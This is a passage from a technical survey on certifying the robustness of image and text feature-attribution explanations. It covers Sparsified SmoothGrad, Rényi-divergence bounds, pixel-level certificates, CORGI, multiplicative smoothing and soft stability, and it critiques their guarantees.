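Their remedy, Sparsified SmoothGrad, gives the highest-scoring pixels on each noisy copy (the top tenth, say) a score of 1 and the rest a score of 0 before averaging. A pixel's averaged score is then the share of noisy copies in which it reached the top tenth. Two pixels whose scaled gradients differ by only 0.03 might now have averaged scores of 0.9 and 0.2.

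A second variant supports this explanation. It sets the top 1% of scores to 1 and everything outside the top 10% to 0, with a sliding scale in between. Its guarantees were nearly as good as those for zeros and ones. Without the cap on the top 1%, they were almost vacuous again, so a few extreme values seem to have been the main cause of the weak guarantees.

Levine and colleagues tested the certificate on 64 ImageNet photographs with a standard network. They set K to a fifth of all scores and allowed perturbations of length up to ρ = 0.03. They report the guarantee that 60% of the photographs met or exceeded. Sparsified SmoothGrad gave a meaningful guarantee at this level. For a version of SmoothGrad that averages squared gradients, the best guarantee covered 0.023% of the top K, or about 7 of roughly 30,000 scores.

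The perturbations in this test are very small. A perturbation of length 0.03 can change one coordinate by about 8 brightness levels if it leaves the others unchanged. The attack by Ghorbani and colleagues could change every coordinate by that much, which makes a perturbation about 400 times as long.

A map with a vacuous guarantee may still withstand attacks. Levine and colleagues could certify almost nothing for the squared-gradient version on ImageNet, but when they attacked maps on CIFAR-10, that version withstood the attacks about as well as their own method. They also note that their certificate looks loose for the larger perturbations in the CIFAR-10 test.

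Scoring pixels as zero or one also allows a guarantee for a single pixel. If a pixel reaches the top tenth in at least half of the noisy copies, its averaged score is at least 0.5, and it stays ahead of every pixel that scores at most L(0.5). Only a limited number of pixels can score higher than L(0.5), because the averaged scores add up to a tenth of the number of pixels. With exact averages, the pixel is guaranteed to stay in the top 20% of the map under a negligible perturbation, in the top 32% at ρ = 0.25σ, and in the top 63% at ρ = 0.5σ. The formula gives no guarantee at ρ = σ.

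### A bound for other norms

In *Certifiably Robust Interpretation via Rényi Differential Privacy*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2021) extend the top-K guarantee to every ℓp norm. They bound the Rényi divergence between noisy copies of the original and altered images, and choose a noise distribution to suit the norm. They also replace the zeros and ones with scores that fall smoothly with a pixel's rank. With only five noisy copies, their maps kept more than twice as much overlap under attack as Sparsified SmoothGrad's, so this seems to use each sample better.

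Their main claim is a much tighter guarantee for ℓ∞ than the one obtained by converting the ℓ2 guarantee of Levine and colleagues, which loses a factor of √d. With a noise level of 0.1, they report that at least 67.2% of the top pixels remain among the top pixels when every coordinate can change by 0.02. This lower bound falls to 50.8% for changes of 0.03 and 27.1% for changes of 0.04.

These ℓ∞ figures cannot be right for every map-making method, though the theorem is supposed to cover them all. The example that ruled out strong ℓ∞ certificates for classifiers also works here. Suppose a method highlights the left side of the picture if the pixel values sum to less than a threshold, and the right side otherwise. Adding 0.03 to each of 150,528 coordinates raises the sum by about 4,500, while the noise typically changes it by only 39. If the threshold is halfway between the original and raised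 sums, the highlight switches sides in practically every noisy copy, and none of the original top pixels remain among the top pixels.

The error seems to arise where the proof calculates the divergence for a shift in one coordinate and applies it to the whole image. The divergences of all the coordinates add up, and for the noise shapes used against ℓ∞ perturbations, the total can be far larger than the single-coordinate value. For Gaussian noise and the ℓ2 norm, the two are equal, so this objection does not affect the ℓ2 guarantee.

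Liu and colleagues could not have found the problem in their experiments, because they designed the perturbations to attack the plain gradient map and then applied them to the smoothed one. They measured overlaps of 67.4%, 65.6% and 62.8% at the three sizes, but a perturbation aimed at the smoothed map could reduce the overlap further.

### A certificate for each pixel

A top-K guarantee is one number for the whole image. It might guarantee that 70% of the highlighted pixels stay highlighted, but not which ones. In *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025) certify each pixel separately and draw the result as a map.

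They treat "in the top K per cent" as a label that each pixel either has or lacks. This turns the map into the output of many small two-class classifiers, one for each pixel, which all vote on the same noisy copies. The procedure has three steps:

1. Compute the attribution map for each of 100 noisy copies of the image, and label every pixel "important" if it is in the top K per cent of that map and "unimportant" otherwise.
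2. For each pixel, test whether the more frequent label has a true share above a threshold τ.
3. If the test succeeds, certify that label. If not, abstain on that pixel.

Every certified pixel gets the same radius,

R = σΦ⁻¹(τ).

With τ = 0.75 and σ = 0.15, the radius is 0.10. The formula has no factor of 2 because each pixel's vote share only has to stay above one half, not exceed another pixel's score.

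Within this radius, a certified pixel cannot switch from important to unimportant or back. Anani and colleagues rely on a theorem under which the output also stays identical. This is too strong, because a vote share just above 0.75 can fall almost to 0.5 within the radius, so the procedure might abstain on that pixel in the altered image.

The certification works with any attribution method because it needs only the maps. Anani and colleagues tested it with twelve attribution methods on five ImageNet networks, including one vision transformer, using 100 photographs. They chose photographs that two of the networks classified with high confidence, so the results may be somewhat better than for typical images.

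### How the certified share falls with the radius

Anani and colleagues keep τ at 0.75 and raise the noise level, which increases the radius from 0.10 to 0.17 and then 0.22. On all five networks, most methods certify fewer pixels at each increase, because heavier noise makes a pixel's rank vary more from copy to copy. The methods differ greatly in how many pixels they can certify. The table summarises the results for ResNet-18, the network they study in most detail. Maps from the last layer start as a coarse grid, which Anani and colleagues enlarge to the size of the photograph.

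| Method | How it scores a pixel | Certified share, input pixels | Certified share, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | rate of change of the class score | near zero | high, but the map is almost constant |
| Integrated gradients | rates of change added up along a path from a blank image | near zero | below most activation-map methods |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) | share of the class score, passed back layer by layer | second highest | below most activation-map methods |
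| Grad-CAM++ and Layer-CAM | weighted sum of a layer's activation maps | low | highest among activation-map methods |
| Occlusion | drop in the class score when a blank patch covers the pixel | low | much better than on input pixels |
| RISE | average class score over random masks that keep the pixel visible | highest at all three radii | high |

Coarse maps are generally more stable than fine ones, presumably because each cell of a coarse grid combines evidence from many pixels. RISE also averages over thousands of random masks before smoothing adds noise, so it already has some of the same stability. On the transformer, the activation-map methods did poorly, but RISE still certified a large share of the pixels.

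This stability takes a lot of computation. A single RISE map uses 6,000 masked copies of the image, so 100 noisy maps require 600,000 runs of the network, six times as many as Cohen's procedure uses to certify a label.

Raising τ with the noise fixed would also enlarge the radius. At τ = 0.95 and σ = 0.15, the radius would be 0.25, but the certified share was zero for every method because sampling was capped at 100 copies. Even if all 100 copies agree, the vote confirms a share of at most about 0.93 at a failure probability of 0.1%, which is below the required 0.95.

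These radii are larger than the 0.03 that Levine and colleagues used, but still far too small to cover the attacks that motivated the work. Changing every coordinate of a photograph by 8 levels produces a perturbation with an ℓ2 length 55 times the largest of the three radii.

### Stable maps that explain nothing

The share of certified pixels is a poor measure of how useful a map is, because a map that was the same for every input would be perfectly stable under any perturbation. The gradient method at the last layer of ResNet-18 has one of the highest certified shares in the study, but its map is nearly the same grid pattern for every photograph.

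The certified share also depends on K. Suppose a method gave every pixel a new random score in each noisy copy. At K = 5%, each pixel would land in the bottom 95% in about 95% of the copies. With enough samples, the procedure would certify every pixel as unimportant, and the certified share would be 100%. At K = 30%, the same method would get no certificates, because 70% is below the threshold of 75%. The pixels certified as important are therefore more informative.

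Anani and colleagues run two further tests on those pixels. The first measures localization. They join four photographs of different classes into a 2 × 2 grid, ask for an explanation of one class, and measure what share of the pixels certified as important fall in the photograph of that class. A random map would score 25%. At K = 10%, LRP, RISE and occlusion score close to 100%. The gradient map at the last layer scores about the same as a random map, despite its high certified share. On input pixels, the gradient map has the best localization score of any method at radius 0.10, but its certified share there is almost zero, so the score is based on very few pixels.

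The second test measures faithfulness, or whether the highlighted pixels drove the prediction. Anani and colleagues blank out the pixels certified as important, starting with the most important, and record how far the network's confidence falls. On input pixels, LRP and RISE cause the steepest drop. At the last layer, the gradient method also causes a steep drop, although it localizes no better than chance. Blanking out a regular grid probably makes the photograph look unlike anything the network has seen, which lowers its confidence whatever the grid covers. A large drop is therefore weak evidence of faithfulness on its own.

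LRP and RISE do well on all three measures, so they are the best supported choices here. But nobody has an independent record of why a network made a prediction, and neither test proves that the map is right.

### What the smoothed map describes

The certificate covers the smoothed map, not the ordinary map of the clean photograph, and the two can differ substantially. In the toy network, the ordinary map at (0.50, 0.49) correctly shows that only the first pixel matters there, while the smoothed map gives the two pixels nearly equal importance. The smoothed map fairly summarizes the network's behaviour around the input, but it doesn't show how abruptly that behaviour changes.

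The smoothed map may also explain the wrong prediction. Levine and colleagues average maps from many noisy copies, and each map explains whichever class scores highest on its own copy. They used a standard ImageNet network, and networks trained only on clean images classify noisy ones very poorly. With heavy noise, many of the averaged maps would therefore explain classes that the network did not predict for the clean photograph. Training the network on noisy images or always explaining the class predicted for the clean photograph would reduce the problem.

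A certificate for the attribution map does not cover the predicted label, so a perturbation within the certified radius could leave the map unchanged and still change the prediction, unless a separate certificate covers the prediction.

### Certifying the ordinary map without noise

*Certified Interpretability Robustness for Class Activation Mapping* (Gu, Weng and colleagues, 2023) presents CORGI, which certifies the ordinary map directly. It works with class activation maps, which are weighted sums of the feature maps in a network's last convolutional layer. For a given ℓ∞ limit on the perturbation, CORGI passes conservative bounds through the network layer by layer to calculate the lowest and highest values each point of the map could take. If the lowest possible value among the top k points exceeds the highest among the others, the same k points must stay on top. CORGI then searches for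 the largest limit at which this test succeeds.

This certificate has no failure probability and needs no noisy samples, but the bounds loosen quickly in larger networks. Gu and colleagues tested CORGI on traffic signs of 48 × 48 pixels with a network of only four convolutional layers, and certification took about a minute per image. For one "no entry" sign, they certified the top 15 points of the map up to a change of 0.0009 in every coordinate. That is about a quarter of one brightness level, smaller than any change an ordinary image file can store.

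An attack on the same sign at 0.002 displaced one of the 15 points, and an attack at 0.07 displaced 12. Across 200 signs from two classes, the smallest successful attack was typically about five times the certified size. The true limit lies between the certified size and the size of the smallest successful attack, so at least some of the gap may be due to the attack rather than the certificate.

An ℓ2 radius of 0.10, the smallest in the tests by Anani and colleagues, would cover a change of 0.0012 in every coordinate of an image this small. Smoothing therefore certifies perturbations of a similar size, but for much larger networks and photographs. The comparison is rough because the two methods certify different properties of different maps.

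Gu and colleagues also certify a less strict rule, that the top k points stay within a somewhat larger group. Allowing even a few extra places noticeably increased CORGI's radius, as did choosing k where the map has a large gap between the k-th and next-highest values. The certified radius for the map was still almost always smaller than the one for the network's label.

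## How does smoothing certify that an explanation is enough for the prediction?

A stable attribution map can still highlight the wrong pixels. A more direct test is to keep only the highlighted features, blank out the rest, and run the classifier again. If those features are enough, the classifier should return the same class and keep returning it as we restore hidden features. In this test, the perturbation is the set of restored features, and its size is the number of features restored.

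### Hard stability

Suppose an input has M features, such as the square patches of a photograph or the words of a text. An explanation is a mask m, a list of M zeros and ones with a one for each selected feature. Applying the mask keeps the selected features and sets the rest to zero. Most attribution methods give every feature a score, so researchers usually get a mask by selecting the top-scoring quarter of the features.

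An explanation is hard-stable at radius r if adding any set of up to r features leaves the prediction unchanged. In an invented example, a photograph of a goldfish has five features, and the explanation selects the eye and the fin.

| Features added to the eye and fin | Prediction |
|---|---|
| none | goldfish |
| gravel | goldfish |
| plant | goldfish |
| glass | goldfish |
| gravel and plant | axolotl |
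| gravel and glass | goldfish |
| plant and glass | goldfish |
| all three | goldfish |

No single addition changes the prediction, but one pair does, so the explanation is hard-stable at radius 1 and not at radius 2.

Real explanations can be more fragile than this. Xue, Alur and Wong (2023), in *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, describe a goldfish photograph explained with SHAP, a method that estimates each feature's average contribution across many combinations of the others. A vision transformer still predicted "goldfish" when given only the top quarter of the patches, but adding a single patch changed its prediction to "axolotl".

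As with attribution maps, stability alone is not enough. An explanation that selects every feature is perfectly stable because there are no more features to add. A masked photograph could also get the wrong label and keep it as more features are revealed. Xue and colleagues therefore look for short explanations that are also consistent, meaning that the model assigns the masked input the same class as the full one.

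In their tests, each photograph has 64 patches of 28 × 28 pixels. An explanation with 16 patches leaves 48 hidden, so checking every possible addition would take 2^48, or about 280 trillion, runs of the classifier. Checking only small additions takes far fewer runs: 48 for radius 1, 1,176 for radius 2 and 213,052 for radius 4. Radius 8, however, takes 465 million.

### Smoothing with random masks

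Xue and colleagues avoid this search with multiplicative smoothing, which multiplies each feature by a random zero or one. It has three steps:

1. Take the input, which an explanation may already have masked, and keep each feature with probability λ. Blank out the others.
2. Run the base classifier on the result. It gives every class a score between 0 and 1.
3. Average each class's score over the random masks, and return the class with the highest average.

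A smaller λ hides more features and therefore smooths more strongly.

Adding one feature to an explanation changes the classifier's average score over random masks by at most λ. We can show this by applying the same random masks to the explanation with and without the feature. A mask blanks out the new feature with probability 1 − λ, and the base classifier then receives identical inputs. The scores can differ only in the remaining share λ of cases, and by at most 1, since they lie between 0 and 1. By the same argument, adding r features changes the average by at most rλ.

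Let g_A and g_B be the two highest average scores for the explanation. Adding r features can lower the leader by at most rλ and raise a rival by at most rλ, so the leader stays ahead while 2rλ is less than g_A − g_B. The certified radius is

r = (g_A − g_B)/(2λ).

For example, scores of 0.80 and 0.10 with λ = 0.125 give a radius of 2.8, which covers any two added features. The same scores give a radius of 1.4 at λ = 0.25 and 0.7 at λ = 0.5, and the last is too small to cover even one added feature.

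The gap between two scores cannot exceed 1, so the radius cannot exceed 1/(2λ). The last column of the table applies to an explanation with 16 selected patches.

| λ | Gap needed for one feature | Gap needed for two | Gap needed for four | Largest radius | Patches visible on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | – | – | 1 | 8 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | – | 2 | 4 |
| 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 4 | 2 |

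A gap of 1.0 requires the base classifier to give the winning class a score of 1 on every masked copy. This is hard at λ = 0.125, where the classifier receives on average only 2 of the photograph's 64 patches. Certifying a larger radius requires hiding more of the image, just as it requires adding more noise in Gaussian smoothing.

The ceiling is also a count of features, so it covers less of a photograph when the patches are smaller. Four patches cover 6% of a photograph divided into 64 patches and 2% of one divided into 196. Xue and colleagues suggest grouping pixels into larger features to cover more of the photograph.

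The same formula, applied to the scores for the full photograph, certifies how many unselected features one can remove without changing the prediction. Xue and colleagues certified larger radii for removals than for additions, because the base classifier receives more of the image and is more confident. They also showed that the two certificates together cover every possible addition if both radii are at least half the number of hidden features. With 48 hidden patches, this would require a radius of 24 and a λ of at most 1/48. The base classifier would then receive, on average, a third of one selected patch.

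### Why a unanimous vote is not enough

Taking more samples raises the cap on a Gaussian certificate, but the ceiling of 1/(2λ) applies even when the averages are exact. Random masks only remove features, so masked copies of an explanation never contain a feature from outside it. The base classifier could return "goldfish" on every copy and still switch to "axolotl" whenever one particular patch outside the explanation is visible.

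Gaussian noise also samples neighbouring inputs, so a unanimous vote under this noise is evidence about the model's predictions on those inputs. The masking certificate works only because smoothing would hide a new feature most of the time.

### Why Gaussian noise does not fit masking

Masks are used instead of Gaussian noise partly because revealing a patch is a large perturbation. A 28 × 28 colour patch has 2,352 coordinates, and revealing a mid-grey patch changes each of them from 0 to 0.5, which gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of about 24. With 100,000 samples and σ = 1.0, Gaussian smoothing can certify a radius of at most 3.8, so certifying a radius large enough for a single grey patch would require noise more than six times as strong.

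Adding noise to the mask instead of the pixels can also reveal hidden features. A mask entry of 0 might become 0.3, which shows the feature at 30% of its brightness. The base classifier could then use information that the explanation was supposed to exclude. Multiplying each mask entry by a random zero or one avoids this leak, since an entry of 0 stays 0.

Xue and colleagues require masking equivalence, which means that smoothing an already masked input gives the same result as applying the random noise to the explanation's mask. They prove that additive noise can violate this. They also compared multiplicative smoothing with adding noise to the pixels, using 250 photographs and testing each explanation by adding every possible single patch to it. Multiplicative smoothing made more explanations stable.

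### An exact average from 64 masks

If each feature is kept or dropped independently, 64 patches allow 2^64 masks, far too many to average over. Averaging over a random sample instead would introduce some probability that the certificate is wrong. But the proof requires only that each feature be visible with probability λ, so the choices to keep or drop different features can depend on each other.

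The simplest case has λ = 0.25. The method sorts the patches at random into four groups and gives the base classifier four copies of the input, each showing only one group. Adding a patch to the explanation therefore changes only one copy and moves the average of the four outputs by at most a quarter. This average has no sampling error because it covers all four copies.

Xue and colleagues use a finer version with 64 masks. Each feature starts at a random position on a dial with 64 positions. The dial turns one step at a time, and a feature is visible while it is in the first 64λ positions. At λ = 0.125, each feature is visible in 8 of the 64 masks. The certificate has no failure probability and takes 64 runs of the network, compared with 100,000 for Cohen's procedure. An unlucky set of starting positions could produce a poor classifier, though they had not seen this happen. They got good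 results with as few as 16 masks.

Independent masks would allow a stronger bound. A share (1 − λ)^r of them hides all r new features. These masks affect the selected features exactly as before, so they preserve the original gap. The leading class therefore keeps the highest score if the gap exceeds (1 − λ)^(−r) − 1. At λ = 0.125, four added features would need a gap of 0.71 instead of 1.0, and five would become possible with a gap of 0.95. But the scores would again have to be estimated from samples.

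### What the guarantee costs and how much it misses

Xue and colleagues tested a vision transformer, a ResNet-50 and the language model RoBERTa, which they used to classify tweets. They fine-tuned each network on masked inputs for every value of λ. Accuracy fell as λ decreased, most sharply for the ResNet-50. The other two are transformers, which seem to tolerate missing features better.

Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, later measured the loss with 64 random masks per input. These figures come from an earlier draft of *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, which used smaller test sets than the published version:

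| λ | Vision transformer, ImageNet | RoBERTa, emotion in tweets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no smoothing) | 89.3% | 83.4% |
| 0.5 | 80.9% | 72.7% |
| 0.25 | 66.3% | 39.8% |

At λ = 0.25, where the certificate can cover at most two features, the vision transformer has lost 23 percentage points of accuracy and RoBERTa has lost 44. The emotion task has only four classes, so an accuracy of 39.8% is not far above guessing. Fine-tuning on masked inputs probably reduces these losses, which may be why Xue and colleagues describe the drop in accuracy as small.

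The certificates also cover few images. On their research blog, DebugML, Xue and colleagues report that at λ = 0.125, about 20% of the SHAP explanations for the vision transformer were consistent and had a radius of at least 1% of the image. Each of the 64 patches is 1.6% of the image, so at most about a fifth of these explanations can be both consistent and certified against adding a single patch.

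The smoothed classifiers are probably much more stable than the certificates guarantee. Xue and colleagues used a standard attack on 250 photographs to search for added features that changed the prediction. The explanations often withstood the attack until it could add up to half of the features, while the largest certifiable radius at λ = 0.125 is 6% of them. Xue and colleagues conclude that the certificates are quite conservative, though some of the gap may again be due to the attack missing additions that would change the prediction.

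### Soft stability

Jin and colleagues measure what they call soft stability with the stability rate s_r, the share of additions of up to r features that leave the prediction unchanged. A rate of 1 is the same as hard stability, where no such addition changes the prediction.

In the goldfish example, there are seven ways to add up to two of the three hidden features, including adding none. One of them changes the prediction, so s_2 is 6/7, or 86%. At radius 3 there are eight ways and still only one changes the prediction, so s_3 is 7/8, or 88%. The stability rate can therefore rise with the radius, whereas an explanation that fails hard stability at one radius also fails at every larger one.

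The certification algorithm estimates this share by sampling:

1. Choose how many features to add, from 0 to r, with each number's probability proportional to how many sets of that size exist.
2. Choose that many hidden features at random and add them to the explanation.
3. Run the classifier and record whether its prediction is the same as for the original explanation.
4. Repeat n times and report the share of predictions that stayed the same.

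Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, gives the number of samples. For the estimate to be within ε of the true rate with probability at least 1 − α, it is enough that

n ≥ ln(2/α)/(2ε²).

Estimating with an error of 0.1 and 90% confidence takes 150 samples. This number doesn't depend on r or M because the algorithm estimates a single proportion, as CERTIFY does with p_A. Raising the confidence to 99.9% increases the number to 380, while reducing the error to 0.01 at 90% confidence increases it to about 15,000.

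In the draft's example, a photograph of a cardoon (a thistle-like plant), the prediction stayed the same in 145 of 150 trials (96.7%) that each added up to four patches to the explanation. With 90% confidence, the true stability rate is therefore at least 86.7%. The five changed predictions prove that the explanation is not hard-stable at radius 4.

The algorithm needs no smoothing, so its result applies to the ordinary classifier at full accuracy. Jin and colleagues used it on 2,000 ImageNet photographs, each divided into 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels, and on 10,653 tweets from six classification tasks. For the image networks, SHAP and LIME had higher stability rates than two gradient-based methods, and all four beat randomly selected features. (LIME fits a simple model to the network's outputs on masked copies of the input.) The differences were smaller for RoBERTa.

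The measure can also distinguish between explanations that look alike. A later post on DebugML shows a photograph for which LIME and SHAP select many of the same patches. At radius 2, the stability rate is 0.37 for LIME's explanation and 0.76 for SHAP's. Both would fail a test of hard stability, which wouldn't show that SHAP's is about twice as likely to keep its prediction.

### Mild smoothing

Smoothing may still be useful for raising the stability rate. Jin and colleagues found that smoothing with λ of 0.5 or more often raised it, although a hard certificate at these levels is either impossible or covers at most one feature. The two ResNets gained most, and RoBERTa gained more than the vision transformer. The improvement was larger at small radii. According to the draft, stronger smoothing did not always help more.

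These tests used random selections of a quarter of the features, on 200 photographs and 200 tweets, so they do not show how much real explanations would gain. At λ = 0.5, the draft's figures show accuracy losses of 8.4 points for the vision transformer and 10.7 for RoBERTa, although Jin and colleagues describe the loss as minor. Values of λ closer to 1 presumably reduce accuracy less.

To explain the effect, Jin and colleagues use Boolean function analysis, which studies functions of zeros and ones. They write the classifier's score as a sum of contributions from sets of features, each counted only if the whole set is visible. For example, the goldfish score might be 0.2, plus 0.6 if the eye and the fin are both visible. A random mask keeps both with probability λ², so smoothing reduces the contribution to 0.6λ². Smoothing multiplies the contribution of a set of k features by λ^k. At λ =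 0.8, a single feature keeps 80% of its contribution, a pair keeps 64%, and a set of ten keeps 11%. Smoothing therefore mainly weakens effects that depend on many features at once. The draft identifies these effects as the main source of instability.

Their theorem shows that if the contributions guarantee that at most a share Q of additions changes the prediction, the guaranteed limit after smoothing is λQ. At λ = 0.8, a limit of 30% would become 24%.

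This does not prove that smoothing raises the stability rate, because the theorem assumes that the score's distance from the decision boundary stays the same, and smoothing changes the score. In the goldfish example, the score for the eye and fin is 0.8, so the margin is 0.3 if the boundary is at 0.5. With λ = 0.8, the score falls to 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.64 = 0.58 and the margin to 0.08, so a much smaller effect can change the prediction.

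The proof in the May 2025 version also has a gap. It counts the contributions of sets containing only newly added features, but omits sets that combine added features with selected ones. Suppose the axolotl score jumps when the already selected eye and the plant are both visible. Under the published formula, adding the plant would not change the score. Including the mixed sets increases Q but keeps the factor λ, because smoothing shrinks every such contribution by at least that factor. With this correction, the theorem gives a plausible reason why smoothing often helps, and the shrinking margin may be one reason why it doesn't always.

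### Comparing the two guarantees

Jin and colleagues conclude that their algorithm certifies more than multiplicative smoothing does. In their comparison on LIME explanations, smoothing gives no certificates beyond a radius of 1/(2λ), while soft stability gives informative values at a radius of 100. On RoBERTa, the smoothing certificates were competitive at small radii only with λ = 0.125.

However, the comparison plots two different quantities on the same axis. For multiplicative smoothing, it plots the share of explanations for which no addition of up to r features can change the prediction. For soft stability, it plots the average share of additions that leave the prediction unchanged. If every explanation survived 95% of additions, this average would be 95%, but none would be hard-stable. Soft stability's higher curve could therefore reflect its weaker guarantee as well as a better method.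 The guarantees also apply to different classifiers, one smoothed and the other not.

A large radius means less than it seems to, because s_r gives every set of added features the same weight. If 49 of 196 patches are selected, 147 are hidden. Most of the possible sets contain about half of these, so a random addition at r = 100 typically contains 61 to 86 patches, and raising r above 90 hardly changes s_r.

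At small radii, the largest additions get nearly all the weight. Of the 529,544 ways to add up to three of the 147 hidden patches, 98% add exactly three. The next table shows how easily 150 samples can miss additions that change the prediction.

| Additions that change the prediction | Share of all additions | Chance that 150 samples miss them all |
|---|---|---|
| one particular set | 0.0002% | 99.97% |
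| every single patch on its own, but no larger set | 0.03% | 96% |
| every set of three patches joined edge to edge | at most 0.19% | at least 75% |
| every set that contains one particular patch | 2.0% | 5% |

In the second row, the explanation fails whenever exactly one patch is added, yet its stability rate at radius 3 is 99.97%. This case is contrived, but it shows how success on larger additions can hide failures on smaller ones. Jin and colleagues mention a stricter measure that would expose this failure by estimating a separate rate for each exact number of added features and taking the lowest.

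They also offer a sampled certificate for hard stability, which requires every sampled prediction to stay the same. If all 150 do, their theorem guarantees with 90% confidence that at most 1.5% of additions change the prediction. At radius 3, 1.5% is about 8,000 sets, so the certificate does not establish hard stability as they define it. Ruling out even one harmful set by sampling would take about 1.2 million samples, more than twice the number of checks needed to test every set directly.

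For small radii, direct checking is the better choice. With 147 hidden patches, it takes 147 runs at radius 1, fewer than the sampling algorithm uses. At radius 2 it takes 10,878, about a tenth of what Cohen's procedure uses for one image. Direct checking gives a hard certificate for the ordinary classifier, with no loss of accuracy. Multiplicative smoothing at λ = 0.25 cannot certify more than two features, so its main advantage there is speed. At radius 4, direct checking would take 19 million runs, so smoothing with λ = 0.125 is a more practical way to get a worst-case guarantee, if its accuracy is acceptable.

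### Who chooses the added features?

Jin and colleagues defend the average measure by arguing that hard guarantees are "too conservative to be useful". Their argument is reasonable, because multiplicative smoothing certifies so few explanations and cannot distinguish between most attribution methods. An average is enough for comparing methods, choosing which of several explanations to show a user, or finding models whose explanations are unusually fragile, because these uses don't require finding the one addition that changes the prediction.

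A worst-case guarantee is necessary when somebody is looking for an addition that changes the prediction. Jin and colleagues give law as one of the fields where people need explanations, and a lawyer contesting a decision made with a model's help has good reason to search for the extra fact that reverses it. A stability rate of 99% would be little protection, because the lawyer needs only one of the 1% of additions that change the prediction. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their certificates are statistical and may be insufficient in some high-stakes settings.

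Their other example, medicine, falls between these cases. A doctor who wants more context around the highlighted part of a scan will probably reveal neighbouring patches instead of random ones, but is not trying to break the explanation. Fewer than 1 in 500 sets of three hidden patches are joined edge to edge, so the stability rate gives almost no information about this kind of addition. But the sampling theorem holds for any way of choosing the additions, so drawing them from neighbouring patches would give the doctor a more relevant rate with the same 150 samples.
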